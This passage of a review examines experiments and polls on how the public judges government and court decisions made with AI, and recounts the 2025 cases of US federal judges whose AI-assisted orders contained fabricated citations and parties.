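People in the experiment valued human involvement, but much less than accuracy, low cost or a right of appeal, and it rarely made up for a system's other faults. Every option included AI, so the results can't show how many people would have preferred a system without it.

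Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters*, note that earlier studies have repeatedly found that people trust algorithms more for technical tasks than for tasks that need human judgment. Yet Horvath and colleagues found that people judging the high-discretion parking permits seemed to prefer limiting the official's share to 25%. Perhaps the phrase "a large amount of discretion" made them think of favouritism, though the researchers did not test this. The evidence for this preference is also weak, because both the 4-point effect at 25% and the 3-point effect for low-discretion permits fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

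*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* reports two conjoint experiments, with more than 3,000 Germans in total, that included the option of no algorithm. The first concerned software that predicts where burglaries will happen. Participants preferred no algorithm to a secret one that anticipated 5 burglaries in 100 and cost each household €6 a year. They preferred the algorithm once it anticipated 10 in 100, even though only the software company knew how it worked and nobody had consulted the people affected.

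In the first experiment, participants valued letting the police see the general logic of a burglary prediction program about as much as having it predict another 4.5 burglaries in 100. They valued thorough testing by independent experts no more than giving the police this access. The second experiment added software that predicts skin cancer and had much the same results. If these choices reflect how people behave outside a survey, an agency could win approval for a secret system by making it slightly more effective, and public pressure alone would not make it accountable.

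Wenzelburger and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about effectiveness. They surveyed 2,661 Germans about the same two uses, apparently in the same survey as the second conjoint experiment. Some participants saw only algorithms that detected 5% to 15% of cases, while others saw only algorithms that detected 85% to 95%. The higher detection rates raised general support by only 0.03 for policing and 0.02 for skin cancer on a scale from 0 to 1, and either difference could be due to chance.

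The most likely explanation is that performance matters to people when they can compare two figures. Someone who sees only good systems, or only bad ones, has little to compare them with. Citizens are usually in that position, since they deal with one tax office and one police force and rarely learn how often either one's software makes mistakes.

Wenzelburger and colleagues found that citizens supported the use of an algorithm more if they trusted the institutions involved or cared more about the problem it addressed. These were correlations, and people who trust the police may simply approve of whatever the police adopt. The result still fits Easton's idea of diffuse support. The vaccine experiment suggests a limit, because trust did not make up for people's dislike of a decision.

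### Faster service and less control

An algorithm can improve people's opinion of government in one respect while damaging it in another. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) showed this with a preregistered experiment, publishing their predictions and analysis plan before collecting data. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK, who each read one description of tax administration, one of welfare applications and one of bail decisions.

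Each description came in five versions. In one, people did the work, and in another, AI did it faster, more cheaply or more consistently. The other three repeated these benefits and each added a different problem: the state had become dependent on the AI because it had lost its human expertise, people could hardly challenge the AI's decisions, or nobody could find out how the AI reached them. After each description, participants rated from 1 to 7 their trust in government and their sense that they or the country were losing control.

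| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, with dependence | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, hard to understand | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The favourable version of the text raised trust by half a point, or about 0.36 standard deviations, but it also made people feel less in control. A pre-test with 301 other people may explain why. Those who read the favourable version were more inclined to agree that the government could no longer function without AI and that its decisions were difficult to scrutinise. The text mentioned neither problem, so readers seem to have inferred both.

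When participants read about an explicit problem with AI use, their trust fell to about half a point below its level for human officials. Their sense of lost control rose by nearly 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect. Wuttke and colleagues use the term "failure by success" for a sequence in which early efficiency gains encourage governments to use more AI, wider use makes the problems more visible, and trust then falls. The experiment measured reactions to reading about such problems but did not follow anyone over time, so the sequence remains a prediction.

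People's greater trust in the AI was also partly due to how the scenarios were described. In the welfare version, human officials took four to six weeks to process a standard application, and in the bail version, human judges were described as tired and inconsistent. A better-run human service might have earned as much trust as the AI did. One of the two trust questions also asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", which people could hardly answer without thinking of the speed they had just read about.

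The negative versions were no more neutral. One ended by calling the tax office a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". No version described equally unaccountable human officials, whom people might well have disliked as much. The fall in trust also varied across the descriptions. In the welfare descriptions, where human officials had looked slowest, trust fell clearly below the level for human officials only when nobody could understand the AI.

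### When people distrust the official

An algorithm's appeal depends partly on who would otherwise decide. Henning and Langenbach cite studies in which people preferred automation for traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement. But their own participants thought a human admissions decision was fairer unless the letter explained the individual case, so the type of decision alone doesn't determine whether people prefer an algorithm.

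The evidence is mixed on whether high stakes make people insist on a human decision-maker. One earlier study found that people rated automated decisions as fairer and less risky than expert judgment when the consequences were serious. The vaccine researchers expected a similar advantage for the algorithm but did not find it, although they had no low-stakes decision for comparison. In practice, serious decisions often involve more discretion too, so the effects of stakes and discretion are hard to separate.

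*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* cites 2021 research by Susan Miller and Lael Keiser in which people who had experienced discrimination by human decision-makers were more willing to accept algorithms because they expected fairer treatment. A Black driver who expects bias from a police officer may see a traffic camera as safer.

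Gaozhao and Wright (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, studied preferences about who checks welfare applications in the United States. In their conjoint experiment, participants chose between reviewers who could be AI or human officials of different races, genders and levels of training. Participants of all races tended to prefer a Black woman with five or six years of training. When no Black official was available, Black participants had no clear preference between AI and officials of other races.

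Participants also expected AI to be more efficient than officials but worse at applying equity. Black participants, then, saw AI as worse than an official of their own race but no worse than an official of another race. Survey respondents may picture very different people when asked about "human involvement", and a court or agency that promises it will reassure only those who trust the people involved.

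### What polls add

Opinion polls reach more people than most experiments, but few cover a particular government decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys and 12.4% on survey experiments. Only 21 dealt with public administration, while 99 dealt with AI in general. Attitudes differed considerably from one use to another, so answers to general questions about AI are a poor guide to what people think of its use in a tax office, for example.

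In a 2019 survey for the Center for the Governance of Change, 25% of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour of letting AI make important decisions about running their country. Most people had not used a chatbot at the time, and the question was about handing decisions over to AI, which goes far beyond what most agencies do. The 2026 poll of Californians dealt more specifically with courts, but most respondents had not known about the use of AI it covered, and opinions that people form while answering a survey may not last.

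People can dislike government AI and still accept an institution's right to decide. Someone might tell a pollster that the tax office should use less software, for example, and still pay their tax bill without complaint. Even a reliable poll finding that most people dislike government AI would therefore not show that legitimacy had fallen. To measure a loss of legitimacy, researchers need to compare how similar people judge the same decision made with and without AI, or how the same people judge it before and after learning that AI was used, or make a similar comparison.

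In a 2025 experiment, Wuttke and colleagues asked participants whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. Across all versions of the experiment, 49.0% said less, 31.7% said about the same and 19.3% said more. These figures aren't estimates of British opinion, because most participants had just read about serious problems with AI.

Trust in government rose among people who read the favourable version, yet only 23% of them wanted more AI, a much smaller share than among those who read about human officials. They had apparently read about the modernisation they wanted and felt less need for more of it. Taken alone, the smaller share could be misread as a sign that AI was reducing support for the government.

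### Being told and merely suspecting

In all these experiments, researchers tell participants that AI was used, or would be, and participants have no particular reason to doubt it. The results therefore measure the effect of believing that AI is used. This limits what they show about suspicion, since a litigant who only suspects AI use is less sure of it than the participants were.

Some people remain unsure who made a decision even when they are told explicitly. In the EU budget experiment, participants who had read that the algorithm decided alone still rated the role of politicians at 2.63 out of 5. Those who had read that politicians decided alone rated the process 2.11 out of 5 for technical automation. Participants seem to have brought their own assumptions about how such decisions are made, and people reading a court ruling presumably do the same.

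A simple calculation shows why researchers can't just apply the measured effects to suspicion. Suppose that knowing about AI use would lower a person's acceptance of a decision by L points, and that the person thinks there is a probability p that AI was used. If suspicion were only a weaker form of knowledge, the expected loss would be:

loss = p × L

In the EU experiment, the loss (L) was about 0.35 points on a five-point scale. For someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that an algorithm made the decision, the loss would be 0.07 points, which is probably too small to detect in an experiment of that size.

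Suspicion may also have an effect of its own, because it involves the thought that officials are hiding something. Calling that extra effect c gives:

loss = (p × L) + c

If people resent apparent secrecy, c could be larger than the first term. It could also be negative if people give a trusted agency the benefit of the doubt. None of these experiments can estimate c, because they all openly describe the AI as part of the procedure and nobody appears to have concealed it.

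Measuring c would require a different design. Researchers could show all participants the same ruling and give a randomly chosen group a clue that AI was used, such as a detector's flag or an opponent's accusation, without ever revealing whether it was. They would ask everyone how likely AI use seemed and whether the losing side should accept the result. The press-release experiments by Kadoma and colleagues measured suspicion without assigning it at random, while the experiments on government decisions randomly assign what participants believe but leave them certain about whether AI was used.

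## How the public judges courts whose judges use AI

People are especially wary of AI in courts. Biały and colleagues cite a 2018 Pew survey in which 56% of Americans found it unacceptable to use an algorithm to assess the criminal risk of people up for parole, and 42% found it acceptable. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a German survey about 71 uses of AI, in which respondents saw deciding legal cases as a high-risk use with little benefit to society.

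Polls like these don't show whether a judge who uses AI loses legitimacy. In experiments that compared decisions made with and without AI, the loss of legitimacy ranged from none to moderate, depending largely on what the AI did and who or what it replaced.

### Consulting AI and deferring to it

For *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) ran a vignette experiment with 1,800 people in the United States. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision. Within each half, the experiment randomly varied whether the judge relied on expertise alone, consulted an AI tool but also used expertise, or relied on the tool alone.

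Participants then answered questions about legitimacy and procedural justice on five-point scales. They also picked words from a list to describe what they had read. Each positive word, such as "honesty", added a point to a score, and each negative word, such as "biased", took one away.

The table gives each group's average, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last two columns give the effect size, d, of the drop from the average for the judge who used expertise alone.

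| Measure | Expertise | Expertise and AI | AI alone | d, partial reliance | d, full reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | 3.32 (0.41) | 3.24 (0.40) | 3.14 (0.47) | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Procedural justice | 3.44 (0.47) | 3.35 (0.48) | 3.21 (0.60) | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Word choice | 7.20 (3.17) | 5.59 (4.78) | 1.41 (5.80) | 0.40 | 1.24 |

The two groups in each comparison have different standard deviations, so the calculation uses the square root of the average of their squares. For legitimacy this gives:

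partial reliance: d = (3.32 − 3.24) ÷ 0.405 = 0.20

full reliance: d = (3.32 − 3.14) ÷ 0.441 = 0.41

By the usual convention, the loss from consulting AI is small, and the loss from deferring to it entirely is between small and medium. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 66% of people who read about the expert judge gave a higher legitimacy score than the average for the judge who relied on AI alone. On the word-choice measure, the figure is 89%.

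Participants also chose harsher words for the judge who relied on AI alone in sentencing (0.81) than in bail (2.08), but the legitimacy scores showed no such difference.

The participants came from Prolific, an online research platform, and the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White people, so these averages are not estimates of American opinion.

### This judge or judges in general

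The word-choice effect is about three times as large as the effect on legitimacy, possibly because the words described the judge in the story, while most of the legitimacy items were about judges in general. The first legitimacy question was about how legitimate that judge's decision-making process was, but the next six items were statements such as "Judges are fair and impartial". The procedural justice score also combined one question about the judge in the story with three statements about judges in general.

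Suppose that the legitimacy score is the plain average of all seven items, and that reading about AI changed only people's answers about the judge in the story. The overall score would then fall by one-seventh of the fall on that one item:

fall on the item about this judge = 7 × 0.18 = 1.26 points

The same reasoning for the four procedural justice items gives a drop of 4 × 0.23, or 0.92 points. Both drops are large on a five-point scale but plausible given how sharply the choice of words changed. The whole measured loss could therefore reflect a low opinion of one fictional judge, with no change in people's opinion of judges as a group.

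But if the score left out the question about this judge, or if the general items also fell, then reading about one judge who deferred to AI made people think less of judges in general, which would be much worse for courts. The published averages don't show which is true, but Fine and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could compare the items separately.

Even lower scores on the general items would not show a loss of diffuse support. Someone can doubt that judges are impartial and still oppose abolishing the court, and Gibson's questions in his work on the US Supreme Court were closer to measuring that opposition. A person who has just read about a judge who relies on AI may also have that judge in mind when asked about "judges".

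### Differences by race

Black participants gave higher legitimacy scores (3.30) than White (3.21) or Hispanic (3.19) participants. This difference is a main effect, averaged over all versions of the story, including the one in which the judge used no AI. A difference in how the groups reacted to AI would appear as an interaction between race and the judge's use of AI, which was not statistically significant for legitimacy (p = 0.183).

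The effect of AI on procedural justice scores did vary with race and type of decision together. In the bail story, the judge who relied on AI alone scored 0.39 points lower than the expert judge among Black participants, 0.23 lower among White participants and 0.15 lower among Hispanic participants. In the sentencing story, the gap was largest among Hispanic participants, at 0.35 points, followed by 0.20 among White participants and 0.10 among Black participants.

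There is no obvious reason why Black participants would mind AI most in bail decisions and least in sentencing. Each of these averages comes from only about 100 people, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone bases a theory on it.

According to the study's abstract, Black participants saw more fairness in "AI-augmented decisions" than other participants did. The averages support this only for sentencing by AI alone. When the judge combined AI with expertise, Black participants rated procedural justice about the same as other participants did, or slightly lower.

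Another study gives more support to the idea that minorities are more open to AI in court. Biały and colleagues describe a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng in which people generally preferred human judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judicial decisions more than the majority did.

Fine and colleagues also suggest that judges could increase public trust in AI by endorsing it. For each extra point of trust in AI that participants attributed to judges, their own trust tended to be 0.38 points higher among White participants and 0.65 points higher among Black participants. But the researchers did not vary what participants believed about judges' trust, and people who like AI may simply assume that judges do too.

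### Losing before a human or a machine

Legitimacy matters most to the side that loses, and all participants in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) read about a man who lost. In the first experiment, 1,710 Americans read about John Smith, who failed to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, was refused bail on a drugs charge or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Either a person or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing, and the reasoning was either easy to follow or too complex to describe.

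On a seven-point scale, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points and understandable reasoning by 0.31. The gap between human and algorithm was widest for sentencing and narrowest for the refund, but these differences between cases were small enough to be due to chance.

The type of case mattered more than who decided it. People gave the algorithm that imposed the maximum sentence an average fairness rating of about 4.4, compared with 3.6 for the human arbitrator who refused the refund. They seem to have objected more to the company's refusal to pay for the camera than to an algorithm sending a robber to prison.

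A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail case. The gap was 0.58 points. The standard deviation, estimated from the reported standard error, was about 1.8, so d was about 0.33. That is close to the effect of full reliance on AI in Fine and colleagues' study, although here the algorithm replaced the judge.

In the second experiment, a hearing added 0.29 points and understandable reasoning added 0.30, together about as much as using an algorithm had subtracted. Adding up the estimates gives a score of about 4.4 for both a human judge who offered neither and an algorithm that offered both. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

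Offsetting works only if the human alternative is poor. A human judge who holds a hearing and explains the reasoning scores about 5.1, so the gap remains where courts already do both. Offsetting could help where people now get a decision on paper with little explanation. In the German experiment, an explained automated letter scored higher than an unexplained human one.

Chen and colleagues found that doubts about accuracy and thoroughness accounted for more of the gap between human and AI judges than beliefs about being heard did. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through people's other beliefs. Doubts about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and doubts about thoroughness for 27%. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John had felt able to make his case for 2%.

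People doubted the algorithm's accuracy even though the text described both decision-makers as highly accurate. If accuracy is the main worry, a court might reduce the gap by publishing error rates. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and the percentages depend on assumptions that nobody can check from the data. The experiments also date from 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. People may now trust AI's accuracy more because the models have improved, or less because they have read about fabricated citations.

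### Which part of the judge's work

Judges who use AI rarely hand a whole case over to it. Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, divided a judge's work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out, which includes writing it up. They asked 296 people in Lithuania how much automation would give the fairest result at each stage.

Respondents favoured a moderate level of automation for gathering information, in which a computer collects and filters the material and highlights what is relevant before a person takes over. They wanted less automation in the other stages. Judge Rodriguez's chambers in Texas used their search tool in a similar way to find testimony, so the public may object less to that use than to AI weighing the testimony.

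People in legal professions wanted less automation in the final stage than others, perhaps because they know how much of a judge's thinking happens while writing, though the survey did not cover their reasons. The survey was small and exploratory, used a partly convenience-based sample, and compared opinions about hypothetical levels of automation rather than reactions to a ruling.

Barysė and Sarel also cite an experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach in which people considered a mixture of automation and strong human involvement fairer than a purely human or purely automated process. Fine and colleagues, by contrast, found that people preferred the judge who used no AI. The results may differ because Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked about policing, school admissions and refugees rather than courts. People may want a check on officials more than on judges.

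### Computer research in Kenya

The most reassuring evidence for courts comes from Kenya, where judges face a backlog of about 500,000 cases. In *The rule of law or the rule of robots?*, Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,246 people who matched the country's population by age, gender and region. The survey tested whether people object when a judge relies on legal research by a computer instead of a human assistant.

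Each participant read four short cases. In one, the government had banned bodabodas, which are bicycle or motorcycle taxis, from shopping malls to prevent injuries to shoppers. A man rode his into a mall to stop a violent attack. The court decided whether he had broken the rule, guided by research from either "a legal researcher" or "a special computer program". Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the court's decision was legitimate.

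The average was 3.49 with computer research and 3.51 with human research. A difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.563). Because a study can also miss a real difference, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about 25 times as likely if the type of assistant made no difference as if it made some. The reported statistics also suggest that a true loss of much more than a tenth of a point is unlikely.

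One of the four cases, about a ban on sleeping in a train station, showed a loss of 0.12 points with computer research (p = 0.039). Testing four cases separately gives a nearly one in five chance that at least one will cross the usual significance threshold by luck, so this is weak evidence of a real objection.

This result deserves at least as much weight as the American ones, because the study was preregistered and had a large, nationally representative sample. The study is also closer to what judges actually do. Legal research was the most common use of AI in Jaitley and colleagues' survey of US federal judges, whereas few judges would admit to deferring entirely to a tool, the use that did the most damage in Fine and colleagues' experiment.

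The Kenyan and American findings do not necessarily conflict, because the comparisons differ. Fine and colleagues compared a judge who used AI with a judge who relied on expertise alone. In the Kenyan study, the judge relied on someone else's research in both versions. People may lose a little respect for any judge who relies on help, human or not. If so, using AI would not further reduce respect for a court where clerks already do the research. No single experiment has yet compared a judge working alone, one with a clerk and one with AI.

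The wording may also matter. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* describes the assistant as a "special computer program" in the middle of a sentence about the verdict, and some readers may have overlooked the phrase or imagined a legal database rather than a chatbot. The cases also involved minor rules, and nobody faced years in prison. No study has tested whether Americans would be as relaxed about judges using AI for research, or Kenyans as wary of a judge who relies on AI for sentencing.

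The Kenyan participants also knew exactly what the computer had done. In *How Much AI in Courts is Too Much?*, Glavina describes a different situation in Europe, where judges and clerks also use AI informally and without clear guidelines, which she calls "shadow AI use". A litigant who learns of such use can object to the apparent secrecy as well as to the AI.

The content of the ruling affected the Kenyan ratings much more than the assistant did. Decisions that followed a rule's purpose averaged 3.59, against 3.40 for those that followed its literal text, although people preferred the literal reading in two of the four cases. AI could therefore affect legitimacy indirectly, by changing what judges decide. *Judge AI* (2026) reports that a language model followed precedent more closely than human judges who decided the same cases under nearly identical conditions. In its strictness, the model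 resembled students more than judges. Some litigants would welcome stricter rulings and others would find them heartless, whether or not they knew AI was involved.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

AI can improve a court's work without improving the public's opinion of the court. The strongest evidence about AI's effect on courts' work comes from *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), a field experiment with 1,559 trial judges in 118 Pakistani courts. The researchers built JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches a library of about 128,000 Pakistani court opinions and 943 statutes before answering a question.

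The assistant was randomly assigned to judges. One group of 1,197 judges received the assistant and training in how to use it for judicial work. Another 180 received the assistant and a general course on law and technology, and 182 took only the general course.

Court records were available only by district, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of judges who had received both the assistant and the specific training. In the median district, where about 20% of judges had received both, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. This estimate covers only the first group of judges trained and one year of records after their training.

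The extra speed did not lead to more appeals. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, though the decline did not hold under the strictest statistical checks.

The judges' writing did not get worse either. The detector Pangram flagged more AI-generated text in the opinions of judges who had JudgeGPT, although for those with the specific training the increase could be due to chance. Their opinions were about as long and as readable as before. A language model compared each judge's earlier and later opinions but was not told which was which. It rated the later one better about 59% of the time for judges with the assistant and specific training, against 42% for judges without the assistant. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model's choices 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

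Nearly 60% of the judges' requests in JudgeGPT's logs were for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided what to say and wanted help producing or editing the text. In another fifth, judges handed over more of the substance, for example by asking the assistant what the right decision was or having it write an order with little guidance. These last requests come closest to what people in the American experiments disliked, and they were common even in a programme that taught judges to check the assistant's output and make the decision themselves.

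The experiment did not measure public legitimacy. Mehmood and colleagues surveyed judges and analysed court records, opinions and logs, but did not ask litigants or the public whether they accepted the courts' decisions. The appeal rate is the closest measure, since an appeal is one way of refusing to accept a ruling. But litigants may appeal because a lawyer sees a good chance of winning, or decide not to because of the cost, whatever they think of the court.

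Litigants also can't hold AI use against a judge if they don't know about it, so the steady appeal rate is little evidence of how they would react to finding out. Because judges were randomly assigned access to JudgeGPT, researchers could have learned more by surveying litigants whose judges had it and litigants whose judges didn't, and telling a random half of each group which kind of judge they had. Responses from litigants who weren't told would show whether people are more accepting of faster courts, and responses from those who were told would show how much of that added acceptance remains when people know AI was available.

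## When AI errors appear in judges' own orders

In the experiments on judges and AI, nothing suggested that the AI had made a mistake. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented material. Outsiders suspected AI at once, but this was speculation until both judges confirmed that October that AI had been used (The Washington Times, 2025). In one of the cases, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, an appeals court later removed the judge from the case.

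### The order of 20 July 2025

Mississippi's House Bill 1193, a 2025 law, bars public schools and universities from requiring diversity training and from running offices or courses that promote concepts listed in the law. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued in June, arguing that it violated free speech. On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate granted them a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks a law while the judge considers a longer block.

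The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, including the Mississippi Library Association and a student union at Jackson State University (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). It named two officials as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them. It stated, without evidence, that three institutions had already cancelled diversity programmes because of the law. It attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in the law's text, including "critical race theory", and cited sworn declarations from four people who do not appear in the record.

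The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order on the public docket with a corrected version. According to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, the new version had a filing stamp of 20 July but a signature dated 22 July.

Vance and Bose (2025) reported in *AI ruling?* on 28 July that the errors had raised questions about whether AI had helped to draft the order. The state asked Wingate to restore the original order to the docket. It argued that the appeals court would need a complete record, according to News From The States. Wingate refused on 1 August, relying on a rule that lets judges correct "clerical mistakes" and noting that neither side had asked him to lift or change the restraining order. He wrote that "no further explanation is warranted" about how the errors had arisen.

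The corrected version also contained invented material, citing a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, as a decision of the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court. The news site Mississippi Today publicly questioned the citation that same July (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*).

### Wingate's explanation

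Wingate explained the errors only after Senator Charles Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him on 6 October with nine questions. Grassley asked whether anyone in the court had used AI, whether they had given it confidential material, why Wingate had called the errors clerical, why he had removed the order, and why the corrected version did not mention the original. He also asked about the drafting and checking, the cause of each error, the steps taken to prevent more, and whether litigants in Wingate's court could use AI.

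Grassley also pointed to a double standard. Wingate had declined to explain his own order, even though a magistrate judge in another of his cases had recently ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how nonexistent legal authorities got into a brief.

Wingate (2025) replied on 21 October in a letter to the head of the office that administers the federal courts. He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to bring together public information from the docket. He said that drafts in his chambers normally went through several rounds of review, but someone had posted this early draft by mistake. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

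The judge explained that he had removed the order because people might cite it in later cases, particularly litigants without lawyers. The docket still showed that a new order had replaced it, and the clerk's office kept a copy of the original. He said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm facts rather than a flaw in the legal reasoning. A second law clerk would now review every draft, and staff would print each cited case from a legal database and attach it to the final version.

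Wingate openly acknowledges the missing review in his letter, but he leaves two things unexplained. A tool that only summarised the docket should not have produced parties and declarations that were not on it, so either the clerk asked for more than a summary or the tool failed badly at a simple task. Posting the wrong draft could explain the first order, but not the nonexistent case in the corrected one, which Wingate issued after the state had warned him about errors. His letter does not mention that case.

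### Why the appeals court changed the judge

In August 2025 Wingate replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the final ruling, and the state appealed to the Fifth Circuit. Shortly before the hearing a year later, the court's clerk told both sides to be ready to argue whether another judge should take over. According to *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026), Judge Jerry Smith then asked Rob McDuff, who represented the teachers and students, whether relying on false information from AI was a serious matter. McDuff agreed that it was, but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order.

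Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that an appeals judge asked whether the panel could be sure that made-up citations had not swayed the decision. That question puts the burden on whoever defends the order. McDuff, defending it, could have answered that the false material probably made no difference, because Judge Wingate reached the same result within days after removing most of it. The state could have replied that a judge who reaches the same result after losing much of his evidence had already made up his mind.

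On 22 October 2026 the panel cancelled the injunction and sent the case to a different trial judge, without deciding whether the law is constitutional. Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues. In his opinion, Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". He also criticised Wingate for misreading Supreme Court precedent, so AI was not the only reason the teachers lost.

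Appeals courts rarely replace a trial judge, and the Fifth Circuit's past decisions contain two tests for doing so. Under the stricter test, the court considers whether the judge would struggle to set aside findings that the appeals court has rejected, whether a new judge would preserve the appearance of justice, and whether the change would waste too much work. The looser test is whether the facts might reasonably cause an objective observer to question the judge's impartiality, which is close to the wording of the federal law on disqualification. According to Arrington, the panel found that Wingate's case met both tests.

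The legal ground for removing Wingate was therefore at least partly appearance, and the errors were the main evidence. Law360's *'Grave Errors'* reports that the panel removed him because of "extraordinarily grave errors". The panel also criticised him for taking the original order out of public view, and Smith wrote in a footnote that the judges were "lucky" that the state had attached a copy to a later motion. The reported passages suggest that the concealment worsened the panel's view of him but did not decide the matter.

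Both tests mention appearances, and the second is about impartiality. A careless judge isn't necessarily biased, so the panel needed a way to connect the errors to bias. Smith wrote that the trial court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law, "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". But if AI invented the material, the errors are weaker evidence of an agenda, because a language model asked to draft an order in favour of one side will tend to produce facts that support that side, whatever the judge's politics. The better evidence against Wingate is his own conduct, including signing the order and refusing to explain it.

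All three appeals judges agreed to replace him, but Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the last paragraph, which contains the result. The harsher language comes from Smith and Judge Kurt Engelhardt.

### Four sources of damage

The Mississippi affair involved AI use, false statements, a missing check and concealment. Each could reduce people's acceptance of a court in a different way, and the people who examined the affair stressed different parts of it.

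| Source of damage | What happened | Who stressed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | A clerk drafted with Perplexity. | Nobody treated it as the main problem. Grassley asked about it in two of his nine questions. |
| Error | The orders contained false parties, quotations, declarations and a nonexistent case. | The appeals court, above all. |
| Missing check | An unreviewed draft became an official order. | Wingate, who called it the root cause. |
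| Concealment | The original left the public docket, and Wingate refused to explain. | Grassley most, and the appeals court in a footnote. |

Wingate had an interest in stressing the missing check, because it suggests a single slip that a new procedure can prevent. Grassley's emphasis on concealment is harder to dismiss. The state found the errors within two days, and if Wingate had fully explained them that week, he would have been left with an embarrassing mistake he had corrected. Instead, the questions continued for three months, and he explained the errors only when a senator demanded it.

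Experiments have measured only the effect of AI use itself, and they found little or no loss of legitimacy when a judge used AI only for help. Nobody has tested how much more damage invented citations or a refusal to explain would do. If people react as Grassley and the appeals judges did, they would do far more harm than the AI use.

### Judge Neals and a conviction in Argentina

On the day Wingate withdrew his order, Judge Julien Xavier Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in an unrelated case. The ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports that Neals's opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained fake quotations from them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) traces the errors to an intern in Neals's chambers and a law clerk in Wingate's.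 Neals said the intern, a law student, had used ChatGPT without permission and without telling anyone.

Neals was treated more gently than Wingate, but that may owe as much to differences between their cases as to how he responded. The comparison is therefore uncertain evidence that openness limits the damage. Neals withdrew his flawed opinion, whereas Wingate replaced his order with a corrected one and defended removing the original. But Neals, like Wingate, confirmed the AI use only after Grassley wrote to him in October. Wingate had also blocked a state law on a divisive subject, and his opponent was a state attorney general with every reason to pursue the matter.

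An Argentine court went further than the American ones and annulled a judgment because of the AI use itself. In October 2025 a criminal appeals court in Esquel, in the province of Chubut, overturned a robbery conviction handed down by Judge Carlos Richeri. His written judgment still contained a chatbot's note to its user that the section was re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste. The appeals judges could not tell how much of the reasoning was Richeri's own, and a convicted person is entitled to a judge's reasons. They ordered a new trial before another judge.

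The leftover message proved that Richeri had used a chatbot, but not that the chatbot had decided anything. He might have reached the verdict himself and used the chatbot only to tidy a paragraph, in which case the new trial repeated sound work. The Argentine judges made the court, rather than the defendant, bear the risk of that uncertainty, much as the King's Bench did when it quashed McCarthy's conviction in 1924. That approach makes more sense in a criminal case, where someone's liberty is at stake, than in a dispute over a refund.

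### How one bad order casts doubt on others

A reader who learns that one order contained an invented case has reason to wonder about the judge's other orders. Suppose that 2% of judges' chambers are careless, with invented citations in 10% of their orders, and that the rest are careful, with invented citations in 0.1%. Before hearing anything about a particular chambers, the reader should put the chance that its next order contains an invented citation at about 0.3%. After one bad order, Bayes' rule gives:

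P(careless) = (0.02 × 0.10) ÷ (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.001) = 0.67

The chance for the next order then becomes:

0.67 × 10% + 0.33 × 0.1% = about 6.7%

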